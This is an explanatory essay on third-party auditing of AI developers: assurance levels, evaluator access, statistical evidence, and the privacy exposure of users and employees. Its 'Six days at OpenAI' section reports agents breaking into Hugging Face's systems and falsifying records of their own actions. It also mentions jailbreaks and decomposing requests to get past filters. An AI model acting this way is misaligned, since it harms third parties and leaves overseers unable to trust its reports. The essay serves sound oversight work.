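# Third-party auditing of AI systems and the surveillance risks it creates

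## What a third-party AI audit is, and whom it can expose

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of the developer and its customers checks the developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. Outside auditors already do this for company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains, and the people who rely on their verdicts rarely see the underlying evidence. AI developers also hold evidence that they can't just publish. Some of it is commercially secret or would help an attacker, and much of the rest is other people's words, such as users' conversations with a chatbot or employees' messages to one another. An auditor with enough access to check the developer can usually also learn a good deal about those people.

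The idea of third-party AI auditing took its present form around 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that published ethics principles were not enough, because outsiders had no good way to tell whether a developer followed them. It asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely, and proposed giving outside auditors privileged access to private information to check those claims.

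### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company that runs a chatbot tells its customers, "We delete chats after 30 days and block requests for weapons help." An audit can start from this claim, but it is too loose to check. It leaves unclear whether deletion covers backups and the copies that engineers took to train the next model, and whether blocking means every request in every language or only most of them. Somebody has to settle these points in writing, and the result is the criterion. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an international standard for auditors, criteria can come from the law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policies. Two workable criteria for this company might be that nobody can recover a chat from any company system on day 31, and that the chatbot refuses at least 99% of the requests on an agreed test list.

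A developer audited only against its own claims can pass by claiming very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable systems, gives the hypothetical example of a developer whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". Confirming that would be worth very little, so the paper recommends that auditors hold developers to outside standards as well as to their own statements.

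The auditor then needs evidence. To test deletion, an auditor could open a few accounts, plant chats containing unusual phrases, wait until day 31 and search the databases and backups for them. The auditor would also want the deletion program's records and an hour with the engineer who runs it. To test blocking, the auditor can send the requests on the list and count the refusals. But real users phrase things in ways no test list covers, so a careful auditor will also want to read real conversations.

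The two halves of the company's promise conflict here. To find out how the filter performed last spring, the auditor needs last spring's chats, which should no longer exist. If the auditor finds them, the first half of the claim is false. Otherwise, the second half can't be tested for that period. The auditor can avoid this problem by checking the chats while they still exist. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) separates retrospective audits, which look at past behaviour and can run continuously, from prospective ones, which can take place before a system's release or after a major modification. The chatbot company probably needs both, and a continuous audit gives somebody outside the company ongoing access to fresh conversations.

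ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says the international framework requires five elements in any assurance engagement: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. ICAEW explains that two of the three parties may belong to the same organisation, for instance when a board wants an outside check on its own managers. The third party is the examiner, who must be independent for the engagement to be worth anything.

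Nothing on that list requires anyone to publish the conclusion or act on it. Both matter for AI because the people at risk are mostly outside the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest in their 2026 proposal that auditors publish a summary or a redacted version, give the full report to the board and in some cases to a regulator, and state an assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Someone must then be able to act on the conclusion, such as a regulator who can fine the company, an insurer who can raise its premium, or a government buyer who can choose another supplier. If an auditor finds 200-day-old chats on a backup tape and nobody has that power, the company gets useful advice but its users are no better protected than before.

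### Who checks, and what else looks like an audit

Auditors classify audits by who conducts them. A chatbot company conducts a first-party audit when its own privacy team searches its backups. A hospital that has bought the chatbot conducts a second-party audit when it sends someone to check. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent organisation, and ISO gives certification bodies and government regulators as examples.

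Writers on AI agree on what a first-party audit is but disagree about second- and third-party audits, mostly over whether an auditor hired by the developer counts as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which deals with audits under EU law, classes a firm under contract to the developer as a second party and only an organisation with no such contract as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the same distinction but calls the hired firm an "external" auditor, and counts regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties if the developer has not hired them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) follows the older convention, in which a third party is an ostensibly independent body hired to do the audit, typically against standards set in advance. It treats investigations by journalists or academics as valuable but not conventionally audits.

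Whether one well-known case counts as an audit depends on the definition used. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives as an example of an AI audit the work of the news organisation ProPublica, which examined COMPAS, software that estimates for the US justice system whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported racial bias in it. Under the convention in *Outsider Oversight*, that was not an audit. It seems simplest to call a check third-party whenever the examiner is independent of both the developer and its customers, and to treat payment as a separate question that affects how independent the examiner really is. The label makes little difference to the people in the records, whose exposure depends more on the examiner's access. A hired firm with a login sees far more of their information than a reporter working from outside.

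*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" rather than "audit" for examinations that cover both the technology and the process behind it, because "audit" suggests punishment after something has gone wrong.

A capability evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures what a model can do, such as how far, with its safeguards removed, it could help a novice towards making a weapon, and it doesn't require a claim to test. In Brundage and colleagues' 2026 vocabulary, verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, evaluation measures or characterises, and a frontier AI audit does both systematically. An evaluation may not settle whether a claim is true. Our chatbot's underlying model might score alarmingly high on weapons knowledge while the statement about blocking remained true, because a separate filter catches the requests first.

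A developer writes and publishes a transparency report about itself, so the 30-day figure could appear in one every year without anyone having looked at a backup. Verma and colleagues point out that a system can be auditable without being transparent, because an outsider can examine it using documentation, traceable data and logs even if the public cannot follow how it works.

Government inspection is harder to separate from third-party auditing because ISO counts regulators among third parties. In practice, an inspector has legal powers to enter premises, demand documents and impose penalties, while an auditor usually works under an agreement and leaves penalties to others. Brundage and colleagues (2026) prefer private auditors to direct government audits, partly because spreading authority over several bodies makes politically motivated investigations less likely. They also expect private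 firms to pay better and grow faster than agencies. The EU AI Act mixes the two approaches by having member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, against the law's requirements.

### Whose information the evidence contains

An auditor may handle a model's weights, logs and chains of thought. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model behaves as its makers want. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the program that runs them can run the model. Logs are the records that software writes as it works, such as which account sent which message and when, whether a filter stopped it, and which employee opened the file afterwards. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Evaluators value it because, as Brundage and colleagues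 note in their 2026 glossary, it can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answer does not. It may also repeat whatever the user confided in the question.

Users are the most obviously exposed. A log of blocked weapons requests is also a list of people who asked about weapons, and most of them will be novelists, chemistry students or people who had seen something in the news. If the auditor samples conversations that the filter let through, to look for requests it should have blocked, almost all of them will be about other things, such as illnesses, debts or quarrels at work.

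An audit can also expose a company's employees. The 2026 proposal lists sources that a company might open to auditors, including approval emails, escalation threads, organisation charts, staff interviews and even casual conversations. Suppose someone switched the deletion program off for a week in March and a colleague objected by email. The log will contain the first person's name and the email will contain the colleague's, and the colleague may have reasons for not wanting management to learn who told the auditor.

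An audit can also expose people whose words or pictures are in the training data, many of whom have never used the chatbot and do not know that their data was included. An auditor can see this data with white-box access, which means access to all of a model's internals and, under the 2026 glossary's definition, to its training data. An auditor testing the deletion claim has a good reason to look there, because if engineers copied a chat into a training set in its second week, that copy can remain after the original is deleted.

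An audit can also expose the audited organisation, which is sometimes a state agency. Its model weights, board minutes and security arrangements are valuable to a rival, and records of how it divides its computing power reveal what it is working on. Details of its filter for weapons-related content would help anyone trying to get past it.

Existing rules of conduct best protect the organisation being audited. The 2018 edition of ISO's guidelines said auditors should not use audit information in a way that harmed "the legitimate interests of the auditee". It also called for proper handling of sensitive information, without specifying whose. Brundage and colleagues, in 2026, similarly ask that access arrangements protect intellectual property and security-sensitive information, though they also include user privacy among the things an auditor should examine. The audited company negotiates the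 terms of access and can protect its own secrets. Users and the people in the training data have no part in that negotiation, and employees have at best an indirect one.

### When auditing becomes surveillance

Surveillance is systematic observation of people or groups that gives the observer power over them. It depends on monitoring capacity, which is the equipment, records, access rights and staff needed to observe what people or organisations do with AI. Any serious audit adds to that capacity. For example, a company that has never logged its deletions will have to start logging them before anyone can check them.

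Four conditions largely determine whether the capacity for surveillance becomes actual surveillance: whether the people observed can be identified, whether the record lasts, whether access to it widens, and whether someone with access has power over those people. Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 recent chats to estimate how many weapons requests got past the filter. This is ordinary auditing if the company removes names and account numbers, two people read the sample on a company machine, the company wipes it the same week, and the report gives only a percentage. It becomes surveillance if the chats carry account numbers, the audit firm keeps the sample in case someone disputes the result, a police force or a client of the firm obtains a copy, and one of those new readers can arrest somebody in the sample, dismiss them from a job or refuse them a visa.

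These are matters of degree, and they affect one another. Removing names helps less when the chat itself mentions a street and an employer, and the longer a record is kept, the more people have time to ask for it. Power probably matters most, since the same file can be nearly harmless or ruinous depending on who reads it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and colleagues' theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, leads to a similar test. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) summarises the theory as saying that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows appropriately for the setting in which they gave it, and that the norms governing those flows protect people from harm and balance the distribution of power. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has accepted that the company's computers will process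 the question, but probably not that an auditor will read it, and still less that their employer will.

### The recursive oversight problem

Careful auditors and good contracts reduce these risks, but a structural problem remains, which Trask and colleagues build up from two simpler ones. The copy problem is that no technical barrier stops someone who receives information from using it however they like. Courts or public opinion may punish misuse later, but the sender can no longer prevent it. The bundling problem is that it is hard to share one fact without sharing others, often because the recipient needs the context to trust that fact. Their example is a driving licence shown at the door of an age-restricted venue. The doorman only needs to know whether the visitor is old enough, but he reads the whole card, and he would turn away a visitor who cut out the date of birth and showed only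 that.

Whether a chatbot's filter missed a weapons request is a yes-or-no question, but an auditor has to read the conversation to answer it and may then keep a copy.

When people can't inspect an AI system themselves, the usual answer is to appoint a trusted outsider to do it for them, which is roughly what a third-party auditor is. Trask and colleagues object that this creates "another, even more well informed entity who could misuse information". They call this the recursive oversight problem, because an overseer needs access to be effective, can misuse that access, and so needs overseeing too. For example, an audit that covers users' chats gives the audit firm access to conversations that only the company could read before. If users distrust the firm, a regulator who wants to check its work may gain access as well.

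The regress is worse when each new layer of auditors has to see the same conversations as the last. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Such a body could examine an audit firm's qualifications, contracts and finances without reading any conversations. But to check whether the firm had reported the filter's failures honestly, which is where people most want certainty, it would have to repeat the test using the same conversations.

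Trask and colleagues think it can be avoided. They concede that the copy problem can never be fully solved, but argue that technical tools can deal with bundling and recursive oversight in many cases. They call their approach structured transparency, which means arranging a flow of information so that the agreed party learns only the agreed answer.

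## What evidence an auditor needs, and how much it can prove

To limit an auditor to the agreed answer, people first have to know what evidence that answer requires. Some doubt about the weapons filter will remain no matter how many test questions and real conversations the chatbot company's auditor checks. How much depends on what the auditor can see and whether the auditor looked at the right part of the company.

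### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can describe one system accurately and still leave readers with a false idea of the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it.

The simplest way for an audit to mislead is to cover only the most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose a company's public chatbot reliably refuses weapons requests, and the auditor reports this. The company's engineers also use an internal version that has no filter and can run programs on company servers, and a business partner is testing a preview of next year's model. The finding about the public chatbot is true, but most of the danger lies in the other two systems.

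A finding can also go out of date, a problem Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The auditor tests the chatbot in March. In April, after complaints from chemistry students, an engineer makes the filter less strict, and the chatbot starts answering questions it refused a month earlier. The underlying model is the same, so an auditor who checked only whether someone had replaced it would miss the change. The same can happen when the company gives the chatbot a new tool or lets it remember earlier conversations.

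Components that pass safety tests separately can be unsafe when combined. Suppose a company connects its model to a program that breaks large jobs into small steps and collects the results. The model refuses dangerous requests when it receives them whole, and the job-splitting program contains no dangerous knowledge, so each passes its own test. Together, they may turn a request the model would have refused into twenty harmless-looking questions. Conversely, a model with dangerous abilities may present little risk inside a system with good controls.

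Finally, a company that protects its product well may still protect its secrets badly. Our chatbot may have strong passwords, limits on heavy use and staff who watch for abuse, while its weights are stored on a research server that half the company can copy from. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without filters or any of these safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have lost research secrets to theft.

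An auditor avoids all four errors by looking at more of the company. The auditor needs internal project lists to learn about unreleased systems. Checking whether somebody loosened the filter requires a record of who changed which setting and when, which also documents employees' work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how many of these errors an audit rules out and how much the auditor takes on trust. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

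An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one system. It takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its chains of thought and switch off the filters, and receives an organisation chart and written statements from the company. The auditor mostly tests for dangerous abilities, tries to get past the safeguards and interviews a few key staff. This can uncover an obvious danger or a glaring gap between a policy and the paperwork behind it. But the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and would miss a system that nobody mentioned. Auditors can already work at this level. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first examples.

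At AAL-2, which gives moderate assurance, the audit takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The auditor sees some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, and records of how the company allocates computing power. They repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, compare written policy with what staff in several departments say they do, and check that the audited model is the one in use. For our chatbot company, this is probably the lowest level at which anyone would discover that the deletion program had been off for a week. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become feasible in early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors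 agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

AAL-3, or high assurance, is closer to permanent supervision. The lead auditor stays for several years, has white-box access to every model and may examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring covers the models' behaviour and the use of computing power, and the auditor has continuous access to internal messages about safety and security. At this level an auditor should catch most concealment, including any large undeclared training run. AAL-3 still requires trust that the monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

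AAL-4, or very high assurance, is meant for cases where the audited party may try hard to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams work continuously, inspect buildings at short notice and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. They also offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power. People relying on the audit then need to trust only that nobody has invented a completely new way of evading the checks and that well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-4 as infeasible when they wrote, and suggested late 2027 as the earliest date for it. They estimated that either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

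Only AAL-4 is supposed to rule out serious deliberate deception by the company. AAL-3 makes deception difficult, but a very suspicious reader could still reject its conclusions if the stakes were high enough. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 may catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss a competent fraud, so the reliability of a clean report at those levels depends on the company's good faith.

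The higher levels cost money, and they may also change what employees write. An employee at a company under an AAL-3 audit has to assume that an outsider may read any message that touches on safety. This may discourage people from hiding problems, but it may also discourage them from writing down half-formed worries, which the auditor also needs to see.

### The dispute over black-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives the auditor a full view of the internals and the ability to retrain the model. Writers define these levels differently. For example, Brundage and colleagues class their AAL-1 audit as black-box, although it gives the auditor the probabilities from which the model picks its next word, which others would call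 grey-box access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to adjust the input step by step towards one that makes the model fail. The inputs found this way often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

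White-box access also helps an auditor tell whether a chatbot that refuses to answer a question about weapons lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which training a model on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid its safety measures. An auditor who can retrain the model can test whether it then answers the question. If it does, the knowledge was already in the model, and anyone who steals the weights will have it too.

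Casper and colleagues also hope that auditors can find evidence that a failure won't happen, which is much harder than finding a failure. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor could compare the model's answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, see no difference in a thousand pairs, and still know little about the next pair. But if the auditor trains a simple program to guess a user's politics from the activity inside the model, and the program can't do it, the model probably doesn't hold the information it would need to pander. This reassuring result would be rare, because a capable model almost certainly registers a plain statement of someone's politics. The program might also fail just because it was a poor program.

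*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also argues that evaluators need more than black-box access. It describes current black-box testing as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". This is a little unfair to good testers, who try to make the system misbehave and don't just rely on what it says about itself.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, argues for black-box access. An auditor who supplies their own questions doesn't need to see the company's code or training data, which protects trade secrets and the privacy of people in that data. The same test works on models with quite different designs, so auditors can standardise it, repeat it cheaply and compare the results. The model's answers are also direct evidence about that model. An auditor who studies only the data or the training method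 can't tell how the finished model will act, because two models trained on the same data can behave very differently.

The two papers disagree less than their titles and summaries suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and say it isn't sufficient in every context, because it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. One of their examples supports the case for deeper access. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions to posts five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider who had read the training objective could have asked about the weighting years earlier.

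Cen and Alur's argument is weakest where they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The developer could also give the auditor a different model from the one it gives the public, a problem that the cryptographic methods discussed later are meant to address. Models may also behave differently when tested. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation among the unsolved problems.

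Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to thoroughly understand the workings of large models, so white-box auditors can find more failures but generally can't prove that there are none. Auditors can also get some of the benefit of white-box access without the developer's weights. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, on openly available models and then tried them on the closed ones.

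It seems most sensible to choose which claim to test before deciding what access the auditor needs. Black-box tests suit a claim about how often the chatbot refuses a defined set of requests. Testing a claim that no determined attacker could extract weapons knowledge requires white-box access, and even that may not be enough. Neither kind of access helps much with checking the deletion promise, because the evidence is in the company's databases and in what its staff remember. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box" access, and it often reveals the most about individual people.

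### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure in which an investigator starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The presumption determines who has to prove their case. Suppose the law presumes that our chatbot meets its target of refusing at least 99% of weapons requests. If an auditor sends ten requests and the chatbot refuses them all, the auditor has no grounds to reject the presumption, and the company passes. The company also has a reason to make further testing difficult, since more evidence can only hurt it.

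If the law presumes that the chatbot misses its target, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. Ten refusals are far too few, because a chatbot that failed a quarter of the time would still handle ten requests in a row correctly about once in every eighteen attempts. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of software used in hiring, and its rules ask for enough data to make the result "statistically significant". But Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't state the presumption, and that a significant result can overturn a presumption but can't confirm one.

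The arithmetic for a run of tests without any failure is short. Let *p* be the chance that the filter fails on any one request, and suppose that the auditor sends *n* independent requests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor then looks for the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time, by solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this figure a 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of a clean run would be less than 5%.

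About 300 clean tests are therefore enough to support the claim that the chatbot refuses 99% of the requests on a list, if the list is much longer than 300 and the auditor picked the tests from it at random. With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.1%. If people use the system 100 million times, a failure rate of 0.1% means 100,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the auditor can't tell from these tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 158,000 failures.

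The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests. The auditor would need 3 million tests without a failure to lower it to 100 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering it to one failure would take 300 million such tests, three times the number of uses.

These figures also assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions often fail. If the auditor writes 30 questions and phrases each one in 100 different ways, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, for which the bound is about 10%. Attackers are a worse problem because they don't choose their requests at random. A strange phrase that always defeats the filter might never appear in a billion ordinary conversations, but thousands of people could copy it once someone posts it on a forum. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything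 about a black-box system without further assumptions. Cen and Alur agree that the auditor must make some assumptions about where the inputs come from.

The more claims an auditor checks, the more likely the auditor is to reject a true one. Suppose all 20 of a company's claims are true, and the auditor tests each with a method that wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one claim fails is about 64%. The auditor can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence for each claim, which means collecting more data.

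The best way to make a test resemble real use is to draw it from users' conversations. An auditor who wants a bound of 0.1% on actual weapons requests needs about 3,000 of them, each written by a real person. Black-box testing protects users' privacy best when the auditor invents the questions, but those questions provide the least evidence about how the system handles real users' questions.

### Six days at OpenAI

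An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows what the work is like when an auditor has far more evidence than anyone can read. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done and why, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' findings and methods. The work was much like an audit, though not strictly one, because the investigators answered seven agreed questions instead of testing a company claim against a standard.

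Three people did the on-site work, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell had described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens.

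The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' behaviour look more innocent than it was. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on this same model, and METR says it can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. It expects that it missed some errors, but says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

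The evidence also had gaps. The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on its staff to extract what they asked for. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. To check how complete it was, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

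The investigators read unedited chains of thought and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, which is more than a typical AAL-1 audit would involve. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied the files and vouched that nobody had censored them. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims, so the outside report does not confirm it.

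The incident also illustrates two abstraction errors. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the tests. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products that month could have written an accurate report without learning about the unreleased model or the disabled filters.

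### What each kind of evidence proves, and whom it exposes

Most of the records in the Hugging Face investigation described software behaviour, so they were easier to hand over in bulk. But the transcripts recorded what the agents did in another company's systems, so they probably contained information belonging to Hugging Face. If the same three people had needed to read 1,300 users' chat histories or a year of employees' emails, they would have faced much harder privacy questions.

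Work on secure access for auditors has so far focused on protecting the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that the British security think tank RUSI produced with Google's support, lists seven risks of letting outsiders in, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation has ended. All seven are real, but none is specifically about the privacy of users or employees.

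Evidence can also leak from the auditor. METR (2026) reported that an app built by one of its researchers was exposed to the public internet for several days in March because a flaw disabled its login. An attacker stole a key that gave access to publicly available AI models. METR also found that some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle, although it believes no attacker reached them.

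An auditor who wants to expose as few people as possible can start near the top of this table and move down only when the claim requires it.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Whom it mainly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The company's written statements | What the company is willing to assert, which matters if a false statement carries a penalty | Few people beyond the staff who sign them |
| Answers to the auditor's own test questions | That a failure exists, or an upper bound on how often the system fails on similar questions | The developer, if the results reveal ways past its safeguards |
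| Weights and activity inside the model | Hidden abilities and weaknesses that questions alone would miss, though rarely that there are none | The developer, and people whose words the model has memorised |
| Records of computing power | Whether the company ran large training jobs that it didn't declare, if the records are complete | The developer or state agency, whose plans a rival could infer |
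| Training data | Whether particular material went into the model, such as chats that the company had promised to delete | People whose words or pictures are in the data, including users |
| System logs and backups | What the software did on a given date, such as whether it deleted a chat, if nobody has altered the records | Users, and employees who changed settings or opened files |
| Internal messages, decision records and interviews | Whether staff followed the company's policy, and who knew about a problem | Employees, especially those who raised objections |
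| Real conversations, with the model's chains of thought | How often safeguards fail in actual use, within the limits of the sample | Users, and anyone they mention |

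## Who appoints, pays and restricts the auditor

An auditor can use only the evidence that a company chooses or is legally required to share. In 2026 the leading AI companies settled most questions about access to evidence in private agreements, which also specified who would do the audits, who would pay for them and how much would be made public.

For an audit to hold a company to account, somebody has to appoint an independent and competent auditor. The auditor then needs access to the right evidence, and has to reach sound findings and publish them. Finally, somebody with power over the company has to act on those findings. The company can block any of these steps, usually without lying.

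### How a company can stop an audit from working

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a friendly one, or give a strict one only an easy question to answer. Experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own reviewers, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, an October 2026 Reuters story carried by NDTV.

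An appointed auditor may still be unable to test the version of a system that is released. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, and that its own outside testing showed the launch version blocking every serious jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) the testers had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test that final version so, whatever the reason, the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

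A company can also shape the findings by limiting what the auditor may examine. Suppose our chatbot company lets an auditor examine its deletion program in April, but not in March, when somebody switched it off for a week. The auditor will truthfully report that the program works.

A company can restrict an auditor more directly by controlling what the auditor publishes. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Some review was reasonable because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. Readers can't know what METR would have written without that approval requirement. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what reviewers published that autumn, out of concern for their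 trade secrets.

Even a critical public report may change nothing, because an evaluator such as METR can recommend a fix but can't order one. Public authorities have stronger powers. They can sue, which is a serious consequence, though it comes after the harm. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

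### What Anthropic agreed with Accenture and METR

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let such evaluators in. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

Anthropic announced its first partner six days later in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could speak directly to staff, but that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how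 they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture may also work for other developers.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on how independent evaluators should be defined. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with a leading supplier, even if the fee does not depend on a favourable result.

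The agreement with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is more detailed and looks stronger. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

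Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' internal design (their architecture) remain off limits. Anthropic said it withholds the design because METR also works with other developers and could leak it by accident, and because it seldom matters to a risk assessment. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. The six are also separated from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

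The ban on customer data protects users but limits the audit. Under these terms, METR could not check whether a company had kept a promise to delete chats after 30 days, or read real conversations to see what a filter had missed. No comparable ban covers information about employees.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more access and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can demand redactions in agreed categories, such as passages that would reproduce confidential intellectual property. METR is in the top tier, which has the widest access and much the same publication rights as the middle tier. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage falls into an agreed category, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified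 and how much access it had, so readers should at least learn of any dispute.

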